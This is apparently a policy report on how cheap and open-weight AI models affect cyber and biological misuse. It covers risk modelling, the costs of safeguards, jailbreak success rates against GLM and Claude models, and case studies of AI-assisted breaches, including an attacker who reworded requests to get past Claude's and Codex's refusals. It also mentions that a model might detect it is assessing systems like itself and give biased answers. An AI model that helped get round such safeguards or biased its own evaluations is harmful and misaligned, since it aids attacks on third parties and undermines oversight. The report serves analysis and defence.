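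Anterola and colleagues call all these inputs illustrative. They are most confident that public release would add more than $1 billion, but this follows almost directly from their starting figure of $500 billion, of which $1 billion is only 0.2%. They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. If defenders used AI to prevent three-quarters of the added harm from the common attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion. The exposure factor is still useful because it shows that a developer would need to measure how often vetted access and other safeguards actually keep attackers out.

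The inputs also go out of date quickly. In October 2025, the best AI models completed about 55% of the tasks in Cybench, one of SaferAI's two benchmarks. By July 2026, the figure was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues. SaferAI's risk models showed considerably higher losses if AI could solve every task in both benchmarks, so the published results for 2025 probably understate what the same method would give today. A benchmark that AI models have nearly solved also can't measure further progress.

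Anterola and colleagues decided that the evidence was too thin to set a threshold for biology. Researchers can check estimates about hacking against records of breaches and simulated attacks, but they have no comparable record of sophisticated biological attacks. They therefore can't check how often people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how much harm results. GovAI faced the same problem but published numbers with wide ranges. Publishing them is reasonable if readers use them to see which assumptions matter, but the numbers are too uncertain to define a legal limit.

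*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to keep such estimates current. Researchers would run trials to measure how much several older models help people do something harmful, then use regression to find which benchmark scores best predict the results. They could estimate how much a new model would help from its benchmark scores alone, and run further trials only for spot checks and for models with worrying predictions.

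A regression needs many trials, and large ones are rare. The 2025 laboratory trial also showed that models that score high on biology tests may give novices little measurable help. A formula fitted to a few results like this could miss the point at which better advice starts to make a large difference.

### What the risk models lack

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that 22 experts identified at a workshop on the subject. Most current models describe one likely attack against a fixed defence. Real defenders respond during an attack and change their systems afterwards, and attackers then change their methods. Researchers could build these reactions into a model, but each one would add more unknown values.

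Most models also treat their inputs as independent, although the inputs probably rise together. A more capable AI may increase both the number of attackers and their chance of success. Suppose each is equally likely to stay the same or rise tenfold. The expected risk is then about 30 times the original if the two vary independently, and about 50 times if they always change together. The number of pairs of inputs that could be linked also grows quickly, from ten pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten.

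Risk models also include only the attacks that their builders thought of. The workshop's experts therefore suggested that many published risk figures may be lower bounds. Such figures can show that a danger is already serious, but a low one doesn't establish that an AI model is safe to release.

Jackson and colleagues warn that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is partly circular. A more capable model might detect that it is helping to assess systems like itself and give biased answers. Nothing suggests this happened in SaferAI's study, but Claude's low estimates of quantities show that even ordinary errors can make the total risk look smaller.

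The hardest problem is checking the risk models against real events. The catastrophes that matter most have never happened, and researchers can't wait for one because the models are meant to help prevent them. Comparing attacks with and without AI will also get harder as criminals come to use AI routinely, because there will be fewer attacks without it.

Researchers can still test parts of a model, as the 2025 laboratory trial did for one step in biology. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Even if two models' estimates of yearly losses differ tenfold, the same precaution may rank first in both, which is enough to help a government decide where to spend its money.

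## Safeguards at low-cost providers

The number of people who can misuse a model depends on both its price and its safeguards. Safeguards cost money because filters use computing power, staff have to investigate suspicious accounts, and customers leave when a model refuses legitimate work. A provider that competes on price has a reason to cut these costs. But filters have become much cheaper, and the widest gaps in protection come from open weights rather than low prices.

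### What safeguards cost a provider

The most detailed figures on the cost of safeguards come from Anthropic, which filters requests to its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first filters, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic gave a similar figure, about 25%, for using its small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer filters add about 1% to computing costs.

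Most of the saving comes from giving every exchange a first check that needs very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces as it writes. For one mid-sized model, the paper estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter. The probe sends the most suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a more accurate filter. Both scores then determine whether the answer is blocked.

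The researchers compared this system with three others by paying testers to seek answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an approach as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| Filter system | Computing cost, relative to the older filters | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
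| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a better one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a better filter | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The evidence that costs fell is stronger than the evidence that security improved. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the older filters' rate, so luck could explain part of the difference. Experts working outside the reward programme also found ways past the third system, though it took a lot of effort.

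Even a successful jailbreak can make a model less useful. Two of the testers' approaches lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. The drop varied so much between approaches that attackers can probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's 1% figure is for Opus 4, a large and expensive model. The share would be higher for a small model, because the second filter would cost more relative to the model it checks. If the filter and the model cost the same to run, checking 5.5% of traffic would add about 5.5% to the computing bill, while checking all of it would double the bill.

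Safeguard staff take up a larger share of revenue at low-cost providers. Suppose a company handles a billion requests a year and blocks 0.05% of them. At two minutes each, reading all 500,000 blocked exchanges would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for nine full-time employees. If each employee costs $100,000 a year, the total is $900,000. That is less than 1% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million, as reported in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A host that earned $10 million from the same traffic would spend 9% of its revenue on this review.

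Providers' losses from wrongful refusals are harder to estimate. Anthropic says its filters' refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older type of filter again, it blocked only 0.073% of traffic, so the new design explains only a small part of the fall. These rates are all low, partly because few customers have a legitimate reason to ask about weapons.

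Hacking is different because defenders ask for much the same help as attackers. In July 2026, a commercial frontier model refused to help Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, respond to a break-in. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A refusal can therefore send a legitimate customer to a competitor with weaker safeguards, though one case can't show how often this happens. OpenAI and Anthropic try to limit the problem by requiring users of their most cyber-capable models to register, which adds paperwork for customers and gives staff more checks to do.

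### Why price competition could weaken safeguards

Most buyers gain nothing directly from a safeguard against misuse. A firm that uses a model to summarise invoices pays a higher price because of the safeguard and occasionally has a legitimate request refused, while the safeguard protects strangers who might otherwise be harmed. Harm to those strangers affects the provider's decision about safeguards only if a court, a regulator or bad publicity makes the provider lose money over it.

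Competition is likely to be strongest when many hosts sell the same open-weight model, because their products are nearly identical and customers can choose by price. Suppose a host charges Z.ai's own price for GLM-5.3, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists as $4.40 per million output tokens, and spends $4 on computing. A filter that adds 23.7% to the computing bill would cost 95 cents and turn the host's 40-cent profit into a loss, while one that adds 1% would cost 4 cents and leave 36 cents of profit.

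Some hosts may still skip filtering to save the 4 cents, and an attacker needs only one such host. If nineteen of twenty hosts filter requests, attackers can go to the twentieth, which then earns extra money by not filtering. The average standard across hosts is therefore a poor guide to how well a market keeps attackers out.

The price gap between GLM-5.2 and its American rivals is a less convincing explanation for weak safeguards. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 can cost as little as a quarter as much as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for similar coding and agent work. If a filter added 23.7% to that cost, GLM-5.2 could still cost less than a third as much as either rival. Z.ai is under more pressure from hosts that sell GLM-5.2 without having paid to train it than from American companies.

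Lawsuits and reputation also give companies reasons to adopt safeguards. Lawsuits threaten a large company with assets in the victims' countries more than a small host abroad. Reputation matters more as a company grows. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, so its shareholders have much more to lose from a scandal.

Business customers ask about safety too. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that access controls and safety claims now affect which models companies buy. Ubicloud, a cloud host, paid an outside firm to produce its *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). But these customers mainly want to protect themselves. A bank has more reason to pay for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data than for one that refuses to help someone attack a different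 bank.

Legal pressure depends on the country and the type of harm. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent experts assess their models for systemic risk, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The code exempts models already shown to be comparably safe and companies that can't find a suitable evaluator. Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, as Stanford's Graham Webster points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A Chinese service may therefore filter political questions heavily and still help with hacking.

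A small host can use an existing filter instead of building its own. The French developer Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size. Hosts of open-weight models have access to the model's internal calculations, so they can also use probes, though someone must first train a probe for each model. These tools make cost a poor excuse for leaving out a weapons filter. They help less with hacking, where a host may lose more money by turning away legitimate customers than it spends on the filter.

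### What tests of GLM-5.2 found

CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 three weeks after its release in June 2026. It judged the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. At hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks. One test scored how powerful an exploit each model could build from 41 recent flaws in a part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

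CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious wording. Defenders also build exploits, to prove that a flaw is real, so a model that always refused would be little use to them. Even so, the result means that GLM-5.2's refusals do little to limit one of the most dangerous hacking skills.

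GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results are evidence of weaker safeguards but don't show how much the answers would help an attacker.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which hidden text in an email or document tricks an AI agent into working for an attacker. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried on the model succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

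These results fit the commercial incentives, because hijacking harms the paying customer while an exploit usually harms someone else. But results from a single model can't show that incentives are the cause. Hijacking may also be easier to prevent, since a developer doesn't have to guess whether the user means well.

SaferAI, which produced the cyberattack models, reported a worse result. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test. CAISI did see refusals, probably because some of its requests stated a malicious purpose.

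Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A model several months behind the frontier can be more dangerous in practice than a leading one if it refuses fewer harmful requests. Suppose a strong model can complete 40% of an attacker's tasks but refuses nine in ten. It would complete 4% of the tasks, while a weaker model that can complete 20% and refuses none would complete the full 20%.

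Z.ai says it strengthened GLM-5.3's safeguards, and it delayed publishing the weights. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. But in simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison may favor Claude because Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, chose the attacks, but a success rate of at least 64% still suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are not strong.

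### Price, openness and nationality

GLM-5.2 is cheap, open and Chinese, so it is easy to attribute its weak safeguards to the wrong property. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, but tested the American models' safeguards with the developers' filters on. This comparison fairly reflects what an attacker would face with a private copy of a Chinese model and public access to an American one, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the models' training and how much from the filters. CAISI notes that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results.

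American closed models can have weak safeguards too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Once these companies learn of a problem, they can improve their filters for every user. Z.ai can do the same for its own service but not for copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

Price is also a poor guide to a provider's safeguards. OpenAI can filter and monitor every conversation in the free version of ChatGPT because it runs the service. In Squire's simulated delivery scam, Claude Opus 5.5 obtained payments even though it was expensive to run, while Grok 4.7 refused every time.

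The developer's nationality explains at most part of the pattern. The Chinese models in CAISI's tests differed from one another in both the biology and hijacking tests. American developers also lose control of an open-weight model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, once someone downloads it. A better comparison would test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service and as a private copy, then do the same for an American open-weight model. Comparing each model's service with its private copy would show the effect of the provider's filters, and comparing the two private copies would show how much the developers' training differs.

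### Which safeguards survive in each channel

The safeguards an attacker meets depend on how they get access to the model:

| Channel | Refusal training | Filters and monitoring | Identity checks and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Works, and the developer can update it | Work if the developer pays for them | Work if the developer enforces them |
| Third-party host | Works unless the host offers an altered model | Depend on the host | Depend on the host |
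| Illicit reseller of a developer's service | Works | Filters work; monitoring is weaker | Apply to the reseller, not the customer |
| Private copy | Users can remove it | None that users can't switch off | None |

A developer that runs its own service can use and combine every kind of safeguard, whether or not it has published the model's weights. For example, a filter can flag a suspicious request, staff can examine the account's history, and the company can then ban the user and improve the filter.

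Safeguards vary widely among third-party hosts. A developer of a closed model can require safeguards in its contract with a licensed host, but anyone can host an open-weight model if its licence allows it, and the developer's filters don't come with the weights. eWeek notes that organisations that run GLM-5.2 themselves must supply their own access controls, logging and monitoring. Some hosts could guard against misuse better than the developer does, but others might not even keep records.

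Illicit resellers sell access to accounts they have stolen or opened under false pretences. The requests still pass through the developer's systems, so its filters can block a dangerous answer. But the developer knows only the reseller's account, which may mix requests from hundreds of people. This makes it harder to spot one person's plan, and a banned customer can buy access again. However, sharing an account among so many people may make its activity unusual enough to attract attention, and one ban then cuts off all of them for a while.

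Only the user can monitor a private copy of a model, and the model's refusal training offers little protection. In hacking tests by AISI, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the refusals barely slowed the researchers. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that thousands of altered models without safeguards are already available on Hugging Face. Many users therefore don't need to know how to remove safeguards themselves.

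The largest open models are too big for home computers. GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters take up 753 gigabytes at one byte each, more than the combined memory of 31 consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Most people must use a host or rent servers, so the safeguards of ordinary hosts still matter after a developer publishes the weights, at least until smaller models can do the same work. However, a company that rents out servers usually can't see what the customer asks the model.

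### Which models governments review

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed frontier models. The Next Web reports that it did not cover open-weight models as of mid-2026. Review matters most for open-weight models because their release cannot be undone. But extending the framework to them might do little by itself, since the strongest ones come from China and their developers have little reason to volunteer for an American review.

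Government institutes do test open-weight models outside the framework. CAISI (2026) published its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the weights became available. Officials could test Kimi K3 earlier because Moonshot launched it as a service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation between those dates. Such a test can warn defenders about a model's capabilities before its weights are released, but neither institute can stop a Chinese company from publishing them.

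Developers also have no agreed standard for deciding when it is safe to publish a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares practice in the EU, the United States, China and the UK, and finds large differences between developers as well as between countries. It proposes a tiered system in which a developer makes a model more open only after rigorously assessing the risks and producing evidence that it is safe. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so outsiders can't tell which test results, if any, would have led the company to keep the weights private.

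## What attackers have done with cheap models so far

In November 2026, three officials at NCSC, the UK's cyber security centre, wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. NCSC linked the rise to cheap AI. Victims suffered effects ranging from outages to compromised systems, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

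The attackers used what NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that guides an AI model through an attack, keeps track of what it has found and runs other programs for it. Developers made these frameworks for security testers, who attack a network with its owner's permission. NCSC says attackers now combine them with cheap, capable open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. This lets them attack quickly and persistently at low cost.

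*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the officials, none of the weaknesses were new and the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Victims could have prevented nearly all of the attacks with ordinary good practice, such as installing security fixes promptly. The attacks are easy to detect because they generate so much activity, though the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

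Existing weaknesses can become more dangerous when attackers automate their searches. An accidentally exposed password might go unnoticed for years while attackers search by hand, but a framework that checks everything an organisation has online could find it in minutes.

Neither Johnson nor Martin quantifies the rise. Some of it could come from better detection, since investigators who have learned to recognise a framework will identify attacks they would once have recorded as ordinary hacking.

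### Incident counts and official warnings

NCSC's figures for the year to 31 August 2026 stop just before the reported rise. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) lists 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed the centre's help and 80 were nationally significant. The centre's previous review counted 204 nationally significant incidents. The fall is some evidence that cheap AI had not caused a large increase in serious attacks in the UK by August, although one year's total can be unusual for many reasons. Most successful attacks also began in familiar ways. In large organisations, 88% started with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or a flaw in a public application or remote service.

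Japan has reported a much sharper increase. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), from the news site Nippon.com, the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, October would bring about 1,600, at least eight times the spring figure. A rush to exploit flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, probably doesn't explain the increase, because PHP's emergency fixes were released on 21 October, after the period ended.

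The article links many of the Japanese breaches to suspected use of AI, but the count doesn't show whether attackers used AI. The number of reports can also grow faster than the number of attacks. If someone breaks into a company that stores data for 200 clients, each client may have to file its own report.

On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). The warning is good evidence that such attacks are happening, but it doesn't establish how common they are or whether the same attackers would have struck without AI.

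The British, Japanese and American reports all place the apparent rise in September or October, so a change in one country's record-keeping is less likely to have caused it. However, the British and American agencies work closely together, so they may have started looking for AI-assisted attacks at about the same time.

The NCSC had been more cautious earlier in November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of software flaws.

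This is compatible with the marked rise NCSC reported three weeks later. The earlier statement compared exploitation with the surge in newly discovered flaws, and attacks could have been increasing since September while still lagging far behind the discovery of flaws. NCSC's later report was about AI-assisted attacks, which used weaknesses that were already known. Some of the harm may also take time to appear, because victims often need weeks to notice and report a break-in.

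### The man who broke into 14 companies

The best-documented case of an unskilled attacker became public in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the security research group OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions in which one man used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. He had copied the agents onto someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, saved the attacker's files and gave them to OALABS.

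The sessions document break-ins at 14 or more companies. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, and the agent worked out the rest. He also asked the agent to edit his CV, which included his full name and education. The researchers believe he was a young man in Addis Ababa.

The models did little to stop the attacker. Claude flagged nine policy violations and OpenAI's Codex flagged one, mostly when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. He got past most of these objections by rewording his request. He eventually obtained suggestions, but the logs contain no evidence that he earned anything. AI had supplied much of the technical skill he lacked, but turning access into money remained difficult.

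Uren identifies the models as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were no longer at the frontier by June. Uren thinks an attacker could by then have automated the work just as well with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a user's own computer. Nobody appears to have tested this on the same targets. If Uren is right, account bans and better refusals on closed models would not stop similar attacks.

The case is weaker evidence about price. The attacker used a copy of Claude that had belonged to a software developer and had other stolen copies in his files, so he may have paid little or nothing for the model. If he stole access because he couldn't afford it, cheaper models would help people like him. But he might equally have wanted to hide his identity, or have been in the habit of using other people's accounts.

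It is also unclear how typical he was. Researchers know about him because he made basic mistakes, and his 14 successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many companies he tried. His case shows that an unskilled person can break into several companies with AI, but not how many others have done so.

### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream described an attack in which a team of AI agents stole data from an Asian government. The Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the attackers compromised at least 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents also scanned the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses.

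Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" because the system could change its approach and correct mistakes without a person stepping in. Taiwan's digital ministry described a larger role for people, saying the attackers had combined manual work with AI agents, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026). Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Blanchard and Satter that "a capable operator" had chosen the target and set the objective.

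These accounts differ mainly in which part of the work they describe. The agents may have done most of the work during the attack, but skilled people had to prepare them. Dream acknowledged this in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, saying that such a system takes much more work than running a model, including careful adjustment to the task and coordination between agents. Dream based its account on nearly 1,400 files it had recovered but declined to share them with Reuters. As a security company, it also benefits from publicity about a new kind of threat.

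The attackers' identity is also uncertain. Dream found internal messages in simplified Chinese, which suggests a link to China, but did not name a group. The ministry said only that the attack came from overseas.

The Taiwan case is weaker evidence about the effect of cheap models than it first appears. CyberScoop reports that the attackers used open-source models, but the two products it names are agent frameworks, which can usually run closed models too. A group skilled enough to build this system could probably have paid for a better model. The attack is stronger evidence that AI lets capable attackers cover more targets at once.

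Counts of attempted attacks would not show a change like this. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025. A campaign that steals thousands of records would not noticeably change that total.

### New attackers or existing ones working faster?

Official reports don't yet show how much of the rise comes from more attackers and how much from more attempts or a higher success rate. The available evidence suggests that much of the rise comes from people who already knew how to carry out attacks.

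Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. The FBI had earlier warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the framework that NCSC considers the most prominent. Most of these attackers are of kinds that investigators were already watching, although some groups may be recent.

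The most detailed evidence on skill comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by Cisco's security research arm, Cisco Talos, of AI logs and files that attackers had accidentally left exposed. Cisco Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. Beginners could produce malicious tools that partly worked, but they struggled to improve or use them. Experts built sophisticated systems and found previously unknown flaws.

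Several of the people in the study fall between these extremes:

| Activity | Skill, as assessed by Cisco Talos | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Building a tool to knock websites offline | Little understanding of programming | A basic tool, after which the model resisted further requests |
| Collecting passwords and access keys | Intermediate attacker, novice-to-intermediate programmer | Data from 54 of 9,180 targets |
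| Running a bulk email system | Experienced with email, weaker at programming | A working system with persistent faults |
| Testing websites, possibly with permission | Junior-to-intermediate tester, weaker at programming | About 1.9 million password guesses without a successful login |

The people in the middle two rows already understood their trade and used AI to make up for weak programming. Someone who once had to hire a programmer or give up can now carry out a plan alone. This group could account for much of any rise in attacks, even if few ordinary people turn to crime.

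The sample probably contains too many careless people, because Cisco Talos could study only those who had exposed their files. That makes it unsuitable for estimating what share of all attackers are beginners. The comparison between skilled and unskilled attackers is more reliable, and including the experts who left no exposed files would probably widen the gap.

Investigators may find it harder in future to tell whether attackers who use AI are new to crime. Johnson reports that attackers increasingly create new software for each target, while security companies have traditionally recognised groups by the software they reuse. A known group with new tools could look like a newcomer. Arrest records would help, because police can check whether a suspect committed similar crimes before using AI.

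### Cheap models or better attack software?

A 5-fold to 10-fold yearly fall in AI prices is only about 13% to 17% a month. Such a gradual fall is unlikely to explain a marked rise within weeks, unless AI became worthwhile for many attackers at about the same time. The spread of a good attack framework could change attackers' behaviour much faster, and so could a better open model, such as GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

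CrowdStrike's observations support the software explanation. Loui said that attackers were getting good results from older open models, such as DeepSeek's, when they combined them with sophisticated software. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. If older models are good enough, attackers could have used them in the spring, so the models alone can't explain why attacks rose in September.

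But the software depends on cheap models. A framework that checks every system and retries after each failure uses many tokens, and at the prices of a few years ago only well-funded attackers could have run it against thousands of targets. Cheap inference probably made the rise possible, though better software may explain why it happened when it did.

Many attackers don't pay the market price. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the people in the Cisco Talos study mostly used closed models, and that some appeared to be using compromised business accounts. The preference for closed models may partly reflect the researchers' search method. They looked for logs left by tools such as Claude Code and Codex, so they were less likely to find attackers who ran open models privately.

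Cost still mattered to at least one person in the study, a beginner hunting for flaws who repeatedly told the model to use as few tokens as possible. The obstacle for another was a model with safeguards that refused to help, so that attacker switched to one without them and went on to copy an app's database of more than 1,300 users.

To separate the effects of models and software, researchers could run an old and a new framework on the same simulated networks, each with an old and a new open model, and record the cost of every success. If the new framework greatly improved the results with the old model, better software would be the more likely cause of the autumn rise. Delaying new models would then do less to limit misuse, because attackers could get more out of the models they already have.

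### Forecasts to 2028

NCSC expects the threat to grow. Its assessment *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) covers the period to 2028, and NCSC says in its annual review that attackers are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by then. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of about 80% to 90%. The forecast implies little about how common such attacks will be, since a single one would fulfil it.

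The review also says that China, Russia and other states are highly likely to use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028. This prediction has little to do with falling prices, because large states can already afford frontier models. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, which fits the evidence that existing attackers have gained most so far.

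Earlier forecasts gave newcomers a larger role. In January 2024, NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years, partly by making it easier for novices to start. The man who broke into 14 companies is the kind of attacker it described. But neither his case nor the later fall in nationally significant incidents shows whether the prediction about overall attacks was right, because he is only one attacker and attacks might have fallen further without AI.

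RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated systems at scale. The attacks the NCSC described in November 2026 already resemble this. If the forecast is right, the damage will depend heavily on how many organisations replace or repair those systems first.

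## Whether cheap AI helps defenders as much as attackers

Organisations can also use cheap AI to repair weak systems before attackers reach them. A model that can find a forgotten flaw for a criminal can also find it for the software's maintainers. Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance, but *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can refer to the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage or the difficulty of an attack. It argues that an overall verdict is probably not very useful, because the goal is to strengthen defence whichever side is ahead. Such a verdict would also hide large differences between defenders, since a browser developer can use AI in ways that a small hospital can't.

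### The case for defenders

A software maker can search its own code for flaws before anyone else does, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. Because of the performance effect, leading AI developers can also give software makers stronger models than most attackers have.

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, has benefited from using AI to find flaws. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox within two weeks in February 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. A much larger search with Mythos Preview found 271 bugs that Mozilla patched, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla did 14 months' worth of fixing in 30 days, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's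 *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that some of the flaws were of a kind that older automated tests rarely find.

Mozilla believes searches like these could end a long-standing advantage for attackers. When only an expert can find a flaw, an attacker can spend months looking for a single one, but finding them all that way is too expensive for a defender. If a model can cheaply find every flaw that an expert could, the defender can remove them all. This argument assumes that the number of flaws is finite and that developers remove them faster than they add new ones.

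Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe reached a related conclusion in 2019 about what happens as attackers and defenders both invest more. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that extra investment tends to help attackers while total investment is low and defenders once it is high.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have a chance p of finding any one of them. Investment raises p for both. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of usable flaws is

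100 × p × (1 − p)

This number rises until each side finds half of the flaws, then falls. However, a fix protects only the machines that have it. If u is the share of available fixes installed on a typical machine, the expected number of flaws that an attacker can use against that machine is

100 × p × (1 − u × p)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Usable flaws if every fix is installed | Usable flaws if half of the fixes are installed |
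|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In this model, when users install half of the fixes or fewer, more searching by both sides always helps the attacker. The benefit of later investment therefore depends on installation as much as on discovery. Defenders also need to find nearly every flaw. Even if both sides find 99% of the flaws and every machine has every fix, the attacker has a 63% chance of knowing at least one flaw that the defender missed.

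The model assumes that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently. If they use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side searches first. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds the more basic condition that companies must invest in defence, because attackers gain if they are the only ones investing.

Other fields may not follow this pattern. Pilz and colleagues note that Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the balance between attack and defence varies widely between military technologies, with missiles probably favouring attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Pilz and colleagues add that once performance nears a ceiling and the leaders' advantage shrinks, safety depends on whether the capability is more useful for attack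 or defence.

### The case for attackers

An attacker needs only one flaw that works, and can retry a crashed exploit for a few dollars without a test programme, a manager's approval or a maintenance window. Defenders risk more when they make a mistake. If an update crashes a hospital's records system, for example, staff may have to cancel appointments. Companies therefore test updates before installing them, and many updates require shutting systems down for a while, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes.

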